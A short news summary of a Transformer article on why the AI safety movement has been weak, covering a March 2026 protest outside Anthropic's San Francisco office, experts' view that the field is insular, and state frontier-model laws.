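Transformer attributes the AI safety movement's weakness to its isolation. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand an end to the AI race. Many of their signs would have confused passers-by. For years the movement had preferred long blog posts and private meetings with officials to public campaigning, partly because its members feared that publicity would speed up the race to superintelligence. In a survey about the field's mistakes, 17 leading AI safety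 experts mainly complained that it was too insular and relied too much on theoretical arguments.

People in the movement also worried that if they campaigned on jobs or surveillance, existential risk might drop out of legislation altogether. Transformer argues that they were wrong, and that everyday worries are more likely to lead people to take existential risk seriously. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told it that people talk about what they are feeling now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The laws of 2025 and 2026 give his view some support, since New York and California passed laws on frontier models while legislatures were also passing laws on chatbots and deepfakes. But neither state needed a mass movement to do this, and Congress, where the movement most wants a law, has not yet passed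 one.
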